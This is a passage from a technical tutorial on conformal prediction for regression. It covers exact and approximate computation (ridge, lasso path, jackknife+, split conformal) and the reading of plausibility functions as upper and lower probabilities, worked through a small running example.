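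For example, suppose the grid is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and halfway values round up. The four old responses are already on the grid. With deleted residuals at the 80% level, the simpler algorithm accepts 5 and 7, so its region is [4, 8). The other algorithm gives a central interval, [4.33, 7.67], and two short pieces, from 3.53 up to 4 and from 8 to 8.47. The short pieces appear because the old scores jump when the candidate moves into a new cell. Both regions have the 80% guarantee, and the analyst tested only six values.

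If the grid depends on the range of the old responses, the rounding rule is not quite symmetric, and the guaranteed coverage drops by at most 2/(n+1). Chen and colleagues used such grids in simulations with 200 features, a target coverage of 90% and 5 to 160 grid points. Both algorithms reached the target. With 100 observations, rounding all the data gave slightly shorter intervals. With 400 observations, rounding only for the fit gave much shorter intervals on coarse grids, because a large sample can average out rounding errors in the fit but doesn't shrink the grid cells.

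### An exact algorithm for ridge regression

Ridge regression needs no grid. Its coefficients are

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X contains the features of the augmented data, Y the responses and λ the size of the penalty. Only one entry of Y depends on the candidate y, so every coefficient is a linear function of y. Each score therefore has the form |aᵢ + bᵢy|, whether the analyst uses included or deleted residuals.

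An old observation can move above or below the candidate in the ranking only where their scores are equal. Write a and b for the candidate's own constants, and reverse signs where necessary so that no slope is negative. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the two crossing points as

y = −(aᵢ − a)/(bᵢ − b) and y = −(aᵢ + a)/(bᵢ + b).

If the slopes are equal and positive, only the crossing point on the right remains. For the observation (2, 3) in the running example, the deleted residual is |6y − 17|/15, and the candidate's is |y − 6|. They are equal at y = 107/21 ≈ 5.10 and y = 73/9 ≈ 8.11, and between these values the observation's residual is at least as large as the candidate's.

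| Observation | Score | At least as high as the candidate's for y from |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | \|3y + 1\|/18 | 5.10 to 7.27 |
| (1, 3) | \|37 − 3y\|/18 | 4.73 to 6.90 |
| (2, 3) | \|6y − 17\|/15 | 5.10 to 8.11 |
| (2, 5) | \|55 − 6y\|/15 | 3.89 to 6.90 |

To find the plausibility, the analyst sorts the crossing points and moves through them from left to right. The count starts at 1, for the candidate's own score. It rises to 2 at 3.89, to 3 at 4.73 and to 5 at 5.10, then falls to 3 after 6.90, to 2 after 7.27 and to 1 after 8.11. Dividing the count by 5 gives pl(y) for every real number y. The method also works for regions with gaps, which can occur when an old score has a steeper slope than the candidate's.

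With n old observations there are at most 2n crossing points, and sorting them takes on the order of n log n steps. The algorithm published by Papadopoulos and colleagues adds 1 to the count for every gap inside each interval, which can take about n² additions, but keeping a running count across the sorted points avoids this. The linear algebra takes about np² operations for p features, where p is smaller than n. Most of that work can be reused for the next new observation, since a different xₙ₊₁ changes XᵀX only slightly.

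Papadopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to nearest neighbours. When the prediction is the plain average of k neighbours and the new flat is among an old observation's neighbours, changing the candidate by one unit changes that observation's signed residual by 1/k. If the new flat is not among them, the residual doesn't depend on the candidate.

### Following the lasso path

The lasso is a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. The coefficients are piecewise linear in the candidate. *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* (Lei, 2017) uses this to find the region from a single lasso fit.

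1. Fit the lasso to the n old observations. A candidate equal to the resulting prediction leaves the fit unchanged, so the path starts there.
2. Move the candidate upwards. While the same coefficients are nonzero, they all change linearly, and so do the residuals.
3. Compute the next point at which a nonzero coefficient reaches zero or a zero coefficient becomes nonzero. Update the set of nonzero coefficients and continue with new slopes.
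4. Within each piece, find the crossing points of the scores as in ridge regression.
5. Repeat the process downwards from the starting point.

The running example has only one coefficient, b. If the lasso minimises half the sum of squared errors plus 2|b|, the original slope falls from 2 to 1.8, so the path starts at y = 5.4. With the candidate included, the slope is (18 + 3y)/19 for y above −6, zero for y from −7.33 to −6, and (22 + 3y)/19 for y below −7.33. The 80% region based on included residuals is [−1.25, 8.25], which is as wide as the region without a penalty, [1.25, 10.75], but 2.5 lower.

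The lasso region is always a union of intervals and usually a single one. Hong and Nasreddine report that replacing the lasso with the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty, guarantees a single interval. Lei proves this only for ridge penalties at least as large as the product of the lengths of the new feature vector and the longest old one. Setting the penalty to this product treats the new observation differently from the old ones. Setting it to the squared length of the longest of all n+1 feature vectors also meets Lei's condition and keeps the non-conformity measure symmetric.

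Lei compared the path method with a grid search and with split conformal prediction. The table gives average interval lengths at the 90% level and the time in seconds to predict 100 new responses. The first three simulations have 100 observations and 10 features, and the last has 200 observations and 500 features.

| Simulation | Grid | Split | Exact path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.57, 32.2 s | 3.77, 0.008 s | 3.51, 0.045 s |
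| Nonlinear | 5.95, 30.5 s | 7.29, 0.008 s | 5.98, 0.076 s |
| Linear, heavy-tailed errors | 18.0, 32.3 s | 20.1, 0.008 s | 17.5, 0.070 s |
| Linear, many features | 4.15, 93.9 s | 4.09, 0.01 s | 3.61, 7.8 s |

Coverage was between 89% and 91%, except for the grid search with many features, where rounding between grid points raised it to 93.7%. The path method was about 700 times faster than the grid search in the first simulation and 12 times faster in the last. But with many features, Lei stopped the search at the ends of the interval around the prediction, so the "exact" method would have missed any separate pieces of the region.

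A heavier penalty makes the old residuals respond less to the candidate, so an extreme candidate stands out sooner and the interval narrows. But it also worsens the fit, which makes the old residuals larger and widens the interval. Lei calls this a trade-off between accuracy and stability, and an intermediate penalty gives the shortest intervals.

### Does a numerical solution void the guarantee?

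Hong and Nasreddine argue that these path methods are not exact in practice because the lasso has no closed-form solution. An analyst has to start from a numerical solution, and the coverage theorem doesn't apply to the result. They raise the same objection to a 2024 method by Li, which extends the approach to general non-conformity measures but requires solving differential equations. These equations describe how the coefficients of a smooth model change with the candidate, and they come from differentiating the optimality condition.

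The objection is weaker for the lasso than for differential equations. Once the analyst knows which coefficients are nonzero and their signs, solving a system of linear equations gives the lasso solution, as in ridge regression. The analyst can then use the optimality conditions to check whether the signs and zeros were right. The only remaining error is the rounding error of computer arithmetic, which also affects ridge regression. A differential-equation solver usually adds an approximation error at every step as well.

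Small errors also reduce coverage only slightly. If each end of an interval is off by at most ε, and the density of the response at the new features never exceeds L, coverage falls by at most 2Lε. An analyst who knows ε can avoid this loss by moving both ends outwards by ε, because any set that contains a valid region is also valid.

The fit also doesn't have to minimise anything exactly. If the analyst always runs 100 steps of an optimiser from the same starting point, and each step uses all the observations symmetrically, the unfinished fit is a valid fitting rule with its own conformal region and full coverage. This argument requires the same 100 steps for every candidate, so it doesn't apply to a path that starts from the finished fit to the old data.

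*Conformalization of Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (2023) measures the numerical error of such paths. On five data sets, its lasso algorithm took 0.7 to 150 seconds, 3 to 66 times faster than an earlier approximate path method. It also came much closer to the minimum of the lasso's objective on four of the data sets and slightly closer on the largest. These results suggest that the numerical error is usually negligible, but they don't prove a bound on it.

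### Regions that contain the exact one

In *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026) compute a region for kernel regression that provably contains the full conformal region. They allow loss functions other than squared error, including smooth losses for quantile regression and for data with outliers. They know of no exact formula for the full conformal region with these losses.

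One method trains a single model, uses it to approximate the scores for every candidate, and bounds the approximation errors. An analyst can then count an old observation whenever its true score might be at least as high as the candidate's. If the approximate scores are 2.0 for the old observation and 2.1 for the candidate, and each could be off by 0.1, the observation counts. Counting this way can raise the candidate's plausibility but never lower it, so the region keeps its coverage.

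Approximations that contain the exact prediction region are wider than it. Hong and Nasreddine complain that the extra width of the regions Lei and colleagues proposed in 2013 and 2014 is known only up to an unspecified constant. Eugene Ndiaye's 2022 approximation also contains the exact region, but has no guarantee about its size. Razafindrakoto and colleagues define the "thickness" of their approximation, which measures how far it differs from the exact region, and bound it for finite samples. They tighten the bound with influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model changes when the weight of one observation changes slightly.

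The same three authors extend the method to several responses at once in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026). An earlier approach searched for the boundary of the region in a finite number of directions, so it could miss parts of the region. The new approach produces an approximate region that contains the whole full-conformal region, and on synthetic data it was smaller than the split-conformal region. The authors prove a bound on its volume when the covariance between the responses is known, but only test the bound empirically when the covariance has to be estimated.

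### Searching only for the endpoints

If the region is an interval, the analyst needs to find only its two ends. To find an end, bisection starts from an accepted and a rejected candidate, tests the midpoint and keeps the half in which acceptance turns into rejection. In the running example, starting from 6 and 14, seven tests place the upper end between 8.0625 and 8.125. Reporting 8.125, the rejected value, avoids losing coverage. Each further test halves the gap between the two values, so ten more tests make it about a thousand times smaller.

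Ndiaye and Takeuchi proposed this kind of root-finding in 2023, assuming that the plausibility function rises to a peak and then falls. If the region has gaps, the search may return only one piece of it.

Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) use a similar search in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* and prove that it is safe for one of their measures. They look for the candidate with the highest plausibility, then search outwards from it for both ends of the region. For a general measure, they describe the result as an interval approximation to the region.

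Their theorem concerns a model f trained on separate data. Full conformal prediction then uses only the residuals r = y − f(x) of the remaining observations. The measure is the distance of a residual from a centre c, which depends on the mean r̄ and variance σ̂² of the n residuals in the bag:

- c = 0 if r̄² is at most σ̂²/n
- c = r̄ − σ̂²/(n·r̄) otherwise

The centre stays at zero when the average error is small enough to be noise, and it approaches r̄ when the model is clearly biased. With at least four residuals, the region is an interval at every level. The candidate f(xₙ₊₁) + c has a score of 0 and therefore a plausibility of 1, so we can start the search there without having to find a peak first.

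The measure helps most when the model is biased. In one test, a model trained on faces of people aged 18 to 50 predicted the ages of people over 50. With ten residuals at the 90% level, the measure's prediction regions had an average width of 2.90, compared with 7.86 for absolute residuals. For people in the original age range, its regions were slightly wider on average, at 3.50 compared with 3.39.

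### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction avoids the search. It fits the model once and sorts the held-out residuals once, regardless of the number of new observations. With absolute residuals, the region for each new observation is f̂(xₙ₊₁) ± q, where q is the k-th smallest of the m held-out residuals and k is (1−α)(m+1) rounded up.

Coverage is at least 1−α, but the fit uses fewer observations and the plausibility function has fewer steps. In the running example, suppose the analyst fits the line to (1, 1) and (1, 3). The slope is 2, the prediction at x = 3 is 6, and both held-out residuals are 1. The region at level 2/3 is [5, 7]. At level 80%, k is 3 (2.4 rounded up), but there are only two residuals, so the region is the whole line.

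The result also depends on the split. Fitting to (1, 1) and (2, 3) instead gives a slope of 1.4, a prediction of 4.2 and a largest held-out residual of 2.2, so the region at level 2/3 is [2, 6.4]. Both splits are valid, as long as the analyst chooses one before seeing the intervals.

Splitting the data widens the prediction intervals less when the sample is larger. In the nearest-neighbour experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the median width at the 99% level with absolute residuals was 33.2 for full and 38.8 for split conformal prediction on the 506 Boston house prices. On the 4,177 abalones, the widths were 16.1 and 16.6. They chose held-out samples of size m = 99, 299 and 399, each one short of a multiple of 100, so that (m+1)α is a whole number at the 95% and 99% levels and rounding does not raise the coverage above the chosen level.

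### The jackknife and the jackknife+

The jackknife uses every observation for fitting and scoring, but never adds a candidate to the data. It computes each observation's residual from a fit to the other n−1. The margin around the ordinary prediction is the k-th smallest of these residuals, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. In the example, the leave-one-out residuals are 1.11, 1.11, 1.67 and 1.67. At 80%, k is 4, so the interval is 6 ± 1.67, or [4.33, 7.67].

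The jackknife interval is shorter than the full conformal region, but it has no general coverage guarantee. Amann notes that for some unstable algorithms, its coverage is essentially zero. The residuals come from fits to n−1 observations and the prediction from a fit to n, and an unstable algorithm can produce very different fits when one observation is added.

The jackknife+, which Barber and others introduced in 2021, also uses the leave-one-out fits to predict the new response. Each fit gives a prediction for the new features and a residual for the observation it left out:

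| Left out | Prediction at x = 3 | Residual | Prediction minus residual | Prediction plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6.33 | 1.11 | 5.22 | 7.44 |
| (1, 3) | 5.67 | 1.11 | 4.56 | 6.78 |
| (2, 3) | 7.00 | 1.67 | 5.33 | 8.67 |
| (2, 5) | 5.00 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The upper end is the k-th smallest value in the last column. The lower end is the j-th smallest value in the column before it, where j is α(n+1) rounded down. At 80%, k = 4 and j = 1, so the interval is [3.33, 8.67].

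The jackknife+ has coverage of at least 1−2α for any symmetric fitting algorithm. A counting argument explains the factor of 2.

1. Take all n+1 observations, including the new one with its true response. For each pair, fit the model to the other n−1 observations and compare the pair's absolute residuals. The observation with the larger residual wins, and a tie has no winner.
2. The fit that leaves out old observation i also lacks the new one, so it is the fit for that pair. If the new response falls outside the interval, the new observation wins at least (1−α)(n+1) of its n comparisons.
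3. Call any observation with that many wins strong. A strong observation fails to win at most α(n+1) − 1 comparisons.
4. If there are s strong observations, they have s(s−1)/2 comparisons among themselves, and at least one of them fails to win each time. So s(s−1)/2 is at most s(α(n+1) − 1), which means that s is at most 2α(n+1) − 1.
5. By exchangeability, the new observation is no more likely to be strong than any other, so it is strong with probability less than 2α.

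The general formula guarantees only 60% coverage in the example. But since α(n+1) = 1, at most one of the five observations can be strong, so coverage is at least 80%.

A more cautious version, the jackknife-minmax, subtracts the jackknife margin from the lowest leave-one-out prediction and adds it to the highest. It guarantees coverage of at least 1−α in general. In the example, its interval runs from 5 − 1.67 to 7 + 1.67, the same as the jackknife+ interval, but it is usually wider.

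To save time, the analyst can leave out groups of observations instead of single ones. Cross-conformal prediction with V groups needs only V fits and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n), which is only 66% for 100 observations and a target of 90%.

### Shortcuts based on leave-one-out fits

Amann's 2025 approximation removes the candidate's effect on the old scores by comparing the candidate's score with a fixed cutoff computed from the old data alone. This is exactly the jackknife when the scores are deleted residuals. With included residuals, the candidate's score still depends on a refit, though some models don't need one. If that score falls and then rises as the candidate value increases, bisection finds each end of the region to within ε in about log₂(1/ε) steps.

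Amann proves that if the scores are stable, the shortcut has the same large-sample coverage given the training data as full conformal prediction. Under further conditions, the expected length of the part where the two regions differ tends to zero as the sample grows. Neither result guarantees that the regions are close in a very small sample. In the running example with included residuals, the cutoff is 1 and the shortcut gives [4.1, 7.9], while the exact 80% region is [1.25, 10.75].

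*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* speeds up the jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax. Instead of refitting the model n times, it corrects the original coefficients θ̂ by one step of Newton's method:

θ̃ᵢ = θ̂ + J⁻¹xᵢℓ′ᵢ / (1 − xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢℓ″ᵢ).

Here ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ are the first and second derivatives of observation i's loss with respect to its prediction, and J is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective. The formula is exact for squared error with no penalty or a ridge penalty. In the running example, removing (2, 5) gives 2 + (2/10)(−1)/(1 − 4/10) = 1.67, the slope a refit would give.

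For other smooth losses and penalties, the theory covers normally distributed features whose number grows in proportion to the sample size. In this setting, all n approximate predictions at the new features converge to the exact ones, and the coverage guarantees of 1−2α and 1−α hold in the limit.

In simulations with 100 observations and a target of 90%, the exact jackknife+ covered between 87.2% and 89.7% of responses, above its 80% guarantee. The fast version's coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the exact version's in every setting. The overlap between the two intervals, measured as their shared length divided by the length they cover together, averaged at least 0.9978. The fast version was 4 to 19 times faster. It saved more seconds with more features, which the paper reports as greater acceleration, but the speed-up factor was smallest with 200 features, the highest number tested.

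On a data set of concrete strengths, the time fell from 1.73 to 0.065 seconds. Both versions had 96.6% coverage and an average length of 37.09.

The paper also proves that, as the sample grows in a linear model with independent features and symmetric noise, the endpoints of the full conformal, jackknife+ and jackknife-minmax intervals approach the same limits. The introduction includes split conformal prediction in this result, but the theorem as printed does not cover it. The number of features grows with the sample here, so fitting on half the data doubles the ratio of features to observations and generally makes the predictions worse, even in the limit.

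### Computation against width

The table compares the methods at the 80% level in the running example. The number of fits assumes a model without algebraic shortcuts.

| Method | Fits | Region | General guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal, deleted residuals | n per candidate, plus 1 | [3.89, 8.11] | 1−α |
| Split, two points held out | 1 | whole line | 1−α |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | [4.33, 7.67] | none |
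| Jackknife+ | n | [3.33, 8.67] | 1−2α |
| Jackknife-minmax | n | [3.33, 8.67] | 1−α |

The fits for the last four methods do not depend on the new features, so an analyst can reuse them for every later prediction. Full conformal prediction has to repeat most of its fits for each new observation. If there are thousands of flats to price, this repetition matters more than the time it takes to compute a single region.

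For least squares and ridge regression, the exact algorithm takes so little computation that there is little reason to accept a weaker guarantee. The lasso path is nearly as practical with few features, but it slows down with many. For a slow, flexible model and thousands of observations, split conformal prediction is the sensible choice because it keeps the full guarantee and its intervals are only slightly wider. When the model is slow and observations are few, the jackknife+ uses the data better than a split. However, an analyst who must guarantee 1−α coverage has to run it at α/2 or use the jackknife-minmax, and both usually give wider intervals.

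## Reading the plausibility function as a measure of belief

The plausibility function assigns a number to each possible value of the response. Cella and Martin extend it to claims about sets of values, such as "the response exceeds 8", which a prediction region does not directly address. The extension takes almost no extra computation, and its error guarantee follows from the coverage theorem. But the resulting numbers are not ordinary probabilities and can be far less informative.

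### Upper and lower probabilities

The upper probability of a set A is the largest plausibility of any value in A. The lower probability of A is one minus the upper probability of the set of values outside A. A claim is therefore as plausible as the most plausible value that would make it true, and it has support only if every value that would make it false is implausible.

In the four-observation example with the new x at 3, the prediction is 6. With deleted residuals, the plausibility is 2/5 just above 8 and falls to 1/5 after 8.11, so "above 8" has upper probability 2/5. Its lower probability is 0 because the complement contains 6, which has plausibility 1. For "between 5 and 7", the most plausible values outside the interval have plausibility 3/5, so the lower probability is 1 − 3/5 = 2/5.

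| Claim about the response | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 0 | 2/5 |
| at most 8 | 3/5 | 1 |
| between 5 and 7 | 2/5 | 1 |
| above 6 | 0 | 1 |
| above one million | 0 | 1/5 |

An upper probability built this way is a consonant plausibility measure, also called a possibility measure. It does not add up as ordinary probabilities do. "Below 4" and "above 8" each have upper probability 2/5, and so does "below 4 or above 8", because the largest plausibility in the combined set is still 2/5.

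If a claim has a positive lower probability, it contains every value with plausibility 1, so its upper probability is 1. If values with plausibility 1 lie both inside and outside the claim, as with "above 6", the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1, so the bounds give no information about whether the claim is true.

### Prices for bets

Cella and Martin interpret the two numbers as prices for a ticket that pays 1 euro if the claim is true. The lower probability is the highest price the analyst would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price the analyst would accept for selling it. At prices between the two, the analyst does not trade. In the example, the analyst would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket on "between 5 and 7". The analyst would pay nothing for a ticket on "above 8", but would sell one for 40 cents or more.

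Someone with an ordinary probability distribution buys and sells a bet at the same price. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains that a single probability can hide whether more information would settle a question. A person may give probability 1/2 to heads on a fair coin, and also to the claim that the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would settle the second question, but no further information would settle the first. Lower and upper bounds on the probability could express this difference, with both bounds at 1/2 for the coin and bounds of 0 and 1 for the word.

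### True claims rarely have a low upper probability

Selling tickets cheaply is risky if the claims often turn out to be true. Cella and Martin therefore call a method valid if

P(upper probability of A ≤ α, and yₙ₊₁ is in A) ≤ α

for every claim A fixed in advance, every α, every sample size and every exchangeable distribution. Applied to the complement of A, the same condition limits how often a false claim has a lower probability of 1−α or more. In their 2020 paper, Cella and Martin call this strong validity, and call the coverage of prediction regions weak validity.

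An opponent can choose which claim to bet on after seeing the data. Uniform validity covers this case by requiring that, with probability at least 1−α, no true claim has an upper probability of α or less. The plausibility function provably meets this requirement.

1. Suppose a claim A is true, so that it contains yₙ₊₁.
2. Its upper probability is the largest plausibility in A, which is at least pl(yₙ₊₁).
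3. If the upper probability is α or less, then pl(yₙ₊₁) is also α or less.
4. By the coverage theorem, that happens with probability at most α. Steps 1 to 3 hold for all claims at once, so the opponent may choose A after seeing the data.

Uniform validity is the coverage guarantee in another form, because the claims with an upper probability of α or less are exactly those that lie wholly outside the region at level 1−α. Reading plausibility as a measure of belief gives a number for each claim without the analyst first choosing a level, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

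Cella and Martin also require pl to reach 1. The proof above doesn't use this condition, but the prices don't make sense without it. If pl peaked at 0.6, the whole real line would have upper probability 0.6, and the analyst would charge 60 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay 1 euro. With absolute residuals, the condition always holds, because pl is 1 at the ordinary prediction.

### What validity does not protect against

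Validity limits how often a claim is both true and priced low, but not what proportion of the low-priced claims are true. For example, a seller could offer tickets for 5 cents in only 5% of data sets and lose every one of those bets without violating the definition.

With Bian and Barber's clock algorithm, conformal prediction can give a low upper probability to a claim that is almost always true. For a fraction of about α of training sets, every ordinary response has a plausibility of at most α, so the claim "the response will be ordinary" has an upper probability of at most α. The algorithm is artificial, but it shows that an upper probability of 2/5 for "above 8" does not mean that the true chance, given these four observations, is at most 2/5.

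The guarantee also holds only on average over x, as Cella and Martin acknowledge. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the flats are penthouses, a single margin of 25 thousand gives 90% regions. For every flat, the claim "the price is more than 25 thousand from its group's average" has an upper probability of about 10%, but it is true of half the penthouses and none of the studios. Cella and Martin doubt that any method could give a useful version of the guarantee at every x, because of the impossibility results for coverage at every x.

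### The same function from a random set of ranks

Cella and Martin show that the rule of taking the largest plausibility in a set also follows from inferential models, a general method for statistical inference that Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu developed. The method represents uncertainty by using a random set to guess an unobserved random quantity, which for prediction is the rank of the new score.

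1. Link the response to a quantity with a known distribution. Without ties, the rank U of the new observation's score, counted from the smallest, is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, n+1.
2. Guess the unknown U with a random set. Draw a number V, also uniform on 1, 2, …, n+1, and take the set {1, 2, …, V}. It always contains rank 1, because a low score means a good fit.
3. Translate the ranks back into responses. The set {1, 2, …, V} becomes the set of all candidates whose score has rank V or lower.

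A candidate with rank r is in this random set if V is at least r, which happens with probability (n+2−r)/(n+1). This probability is the share of scores at least as large as the candidate's, so it equals pl(y).

The example has five possible ranks. As a candidate value moves away from 6, its score passes two old scores at once, so the draws V = 1 and V = 2 give the same interval.

| Random set of responses | Probability |
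|---|---|
| 5.10 to 6.90 | 2/5 |
| 4.73 to 7.27 | 1/5 |
| 3.89 to 8.11 | 1/5 |
| whole line | 1/5 |

The upper probability of a claim is the probability that the random set contains at least one value that would make the claim true. Only the last two sets contain a value above 8, so the upper probability of "above 8" is 2/5. The lower probability is the probability that every value in the random set would make the claim true. Only the first set lies entirely between 5 and 7, so the lower probability of "between 5 and 7" is also 2/5.

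Because these sets are nested, the upper probability of a claim equals the largest plausibility of any value in the claim. Cella and Martin show that their random set is efficient, because shrinking it at any rank without enlarging it at another would leave the plausibilities uncalibrated.

### A random set that isn't nested

For responses without features, Cella and Martin also describe a random set that contains just one rank. The n old responses divide the line into n+1 gaps, and Hill's assumption gives each gap probability 1/(n+1). For the claim that the next response falls in a given set, the lower probability is the share of gaps that lie entirely inside the set, and the upper probability is the share that overlap it.

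Suppose the old responses are 1, 2, 9 and 10, which divide the line into five gaps. Two gaps lie entirely above 5 and a third lies partly above 5, so the lower and upper bounds for "above 5" are 2/5 and 3/5. If the non-conformity measure is the distance from the mean, the nested construction gives bounds of 0 and 1 instead.

The narrower bounds are still valid for any claim fixed in advance. Suppose k of the n+1 responses (the n observed responses and the new one) lie in A. If the new response is one of these k, the other k−1 are endpoints of at least k gaps, so the upper probability is at least k/(n+1). If k/(n+1) exceeds α, a true claim cannot have an upper probability as low as α. Otherwise, the new response lies in A with probability k/(n+1), which is at most α.

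But these bounds are not uniformly valid. Each value between two old responses has an upper probability of only 1/(n+1), yet the new response may equal one of those values. The nested sets are wider partly because they protect against claims chosen after seeing the data. An analyst who knows in advance which claim matters loses information by using the nested sets.

### The case against ordinary predictive distributions

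Cella and Martin argue that a method which reports one ordinary probability distribution for the next response cannot be valid. They first show in their 2022 paper that a valid method cannot cap its probability for a claim below 1 if the claim might be certain. Suppose a method never gives claim A a probability above g, whatever the data, but some exchangeable distribution makes A true with a probability above g. Then for any α between the two, the method always gives A a probability of at most α, yet A is true with a probability above α, so the method is not valid.

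A corollary applies this to predictive distributions that satisfy a condition called tightness. A collection of distributions is tight if, for any share below 100%, some bounded interval contains at least that share of the probability under every distribution in the collection. The collection here is every predictive distribution the method could produce from any data. Tightness therefore means that some bounded interval always has a predictive probability of at least 99%, so the region outside it never has more than 1%. But the true responses could all lie outside that interval, so the method is not valid.

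This rules out fewer methods than it seems to. On an unbounded range, a sensible predictive distribution shifts with the data, so the collection is not tight. For instance, a normal distribution centred on the sample mean moves to one million if the observations do. Cella and Martin say that tightness always holds in practice when the range is bounded. But the interval could then be the entire range, leaving no claim to use in the proof. Cella and Martin do not expect tightness to be essential, but they know of no direct proof without it.

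If the possible distributions include ones with repeated values, there is a direct proof.

1. Suppose all n old responses equal c. The response might be constant, so a valid method must give "equals c" probability 1. Any smaller number would be too low for a claim that is always true.
2. An ordinary distribution must then give "differs from c" probability 0.
3. Now suppose that n of the n+1 responses equal c, one differs, and their order is random. The different response comes last with probability 1/(n+1). The method then gives probability 0 to a claim that is true, which violates validity at α = 0.

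Upper probabilities avoid this conflict because they do not have to add up to 1. If the non-conformity measure is the distance from the mean, "equals c" has upper probability 1 and "differs from c" has upper probability 1/(n+1). The conflict is of order 1/(n+1), so the proof does not show that a good predictive distribution is seriously misleading in a large sample. The proof also does not cover responses that never repeat, which is the setting of the 2020 paper. In that paper, Cella and Martin state the general claim against ordinary distributions without a rigorous proof.

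They also conjecture that only consonant measures can be uniformly valid, reasoning that pl(yₙ₊₁) can hardly be calibrated if pl never comes close to 1. But pl can never reach 1 for some data sets and still be calibrated on average, as can happen with the quantile measure. For such a pl, we can define the upper probability of a set as the sum of the plausibilities of its values, capped at 1. This upper probability meets their minimal conditions and is uniformly valid, but it is not consonant. It is also useless, because it equals 1 for every interval. The conjecture therefore needs another condition to exclude such measures.

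### Simulated failures of Bayesian predictions

The 2020 paper tests a flexible Bayesian method, the Dirichlet process. Its predictive distribution in the simulation gives probability 1/(n+1) to each observed response and spreads the remaining 1/(n+1) according to a standard normal distribution. Cella and Martin used the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles as a 90% prediction interval and simulated 5,000 data sets for each combination of sample size and distribution. The table gives the coverage.

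| True distribution | 20 responses | 30 responses | 40 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.3% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Cauchy | 73.1% | 82.1% | 85.4% |
| Skew normal | 79.6% | 84.7% | 90.6% |

Several of these numbers do not match the printed formula. With n = 20, two old responses have a total probability of 2/21, or 9.5%, so the 5% quantile is at most the second-smallest response and the 95% quantile is at least the second-largest. Coverage must therefore be at least 17/21, or 81%, for any continuous distribution, but the reported coverage for the Cauchy distribution is 73.1%. With n = 30, the interval almost always runs from the second-smallest to the second-largest response, so coverage should be about 27/31, or 87%, for all three distributions. The code presumably computed a different interval.

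The formula still supports the main conclusion, since 87% is below the 90% target. The interval from the smallest to the largest of 20 responses has coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%, for every continuous distribution.

In their 2022 paper, Cella and Martin tested validity directly by drawing five responses uniformly between −5 and 5 and considering the claim that the next one lies between 3 and 5, which is true with probability 1/5. Two Bayesian predictive distributions, one from a normal model and one from a flexible mixture of normal distributions, both violated the validity condition over a range of α. Since the claim is true only 20% of the time, a violation is possible only for α below 0.2, so both methods too often gave the claim less than its true probability.

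### Conformal predictive distributions

In their 2018 paper on conformal predictive distributions, Vovk, Shen and colleagues instead use a signed measure, such as y − f̂(x), so that the candidate's rank rises with y. The share of scores below the candidate's, plus a randomised part of the remaining 1/(n+1), is a distribution function Q(y). At the true response, Q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

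In the example, signed deleted residuals make Q jump by 2/5 at both 5.10 and 6.90. The randomisation leaves the height of Q uncertain by up to 1/5. The table compares Q with the bounds from the plausibility function.

| Claim | Plausibility function | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 0 to 2/5 | 0 to 1/5 |
| above 6 | 0 to 1 | 2/5 to 3/5 |
| between 5 and 7 | 2/5 to 1 | 4/5 |
| between 7 and 20 | 0 to 3/5 | 0 |

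For one-sided claims, the predictive distribution is more informative and also safe. If the claim "at most t" is true, Q(yₙ₊₁) is no larger than Q(t). So if the claim is true but has probability α or less, Q(yₙ₊₁) must also be at most α, which happens with probability α. The same argument works for "above t", even if the analyst chooses t after seeing the data.

Cella and Martin object that Q can be calibrated and still give far too little probability to a true claim that the response lies between two limits. In the last row of the table, for example, Q gives probability 0 to every bounded interval above 6.90, although the response lies above the highest jump in one data set out of five on average. The plausibility function avoids this mistake by giving "between 7 and 20" an upper probability of 3/5, but that value gives little information.

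More data does not remove the imprecision of the plausibility function. Suppose the errors are normal and the sample is so large that the analyst effectively knows their distribution. The true probability that the response is more than one standard deviation above its mean is 16%, but its upper probability is 32%, because pl counts errors in both directions. The probability that the response is above its mean is 1/2, but the bounds are still 0 and 1. Unlike in the coin and dictionary example, the gap between the bounds therefore does not measure how much the analyst has yet to learn.

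An analyst with a one-sided question should use a signed non-conformity measure and answer from either its predictive distribution or its one-sided region. The consonant reading is more useful when the question involves both a lower and an upper limit, or when someone else will choose the question later.

### Does conformal prediction determine a distribution?

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that conformal prediction does not determine a unique distribution for the next response. It produces sets, and an analyst has to make a further choice to turn them into a distribution. Without features, and with the response itself as the score, the ranks suggest a probability of 1/(n+1) for each of the n+1 intervals into which the n old responses divide the line. But the ranks do not determine how that probability is spread within an interval or how far it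 extends in the two outer ones.

Datta and colleagues place conformal prediction in a long dispute about rules for predicting the next observation from earlier ones. In 1939 Harold Jeffreys proposed that a third observation is equally likely to fall below, between or above the first two. Fisher objected that the rule lacked a full probabilistic meaning. Hill later extended the rule to n observations, and David Lane and William Sudderth showed that the rule cannot in general come from a single probability model.

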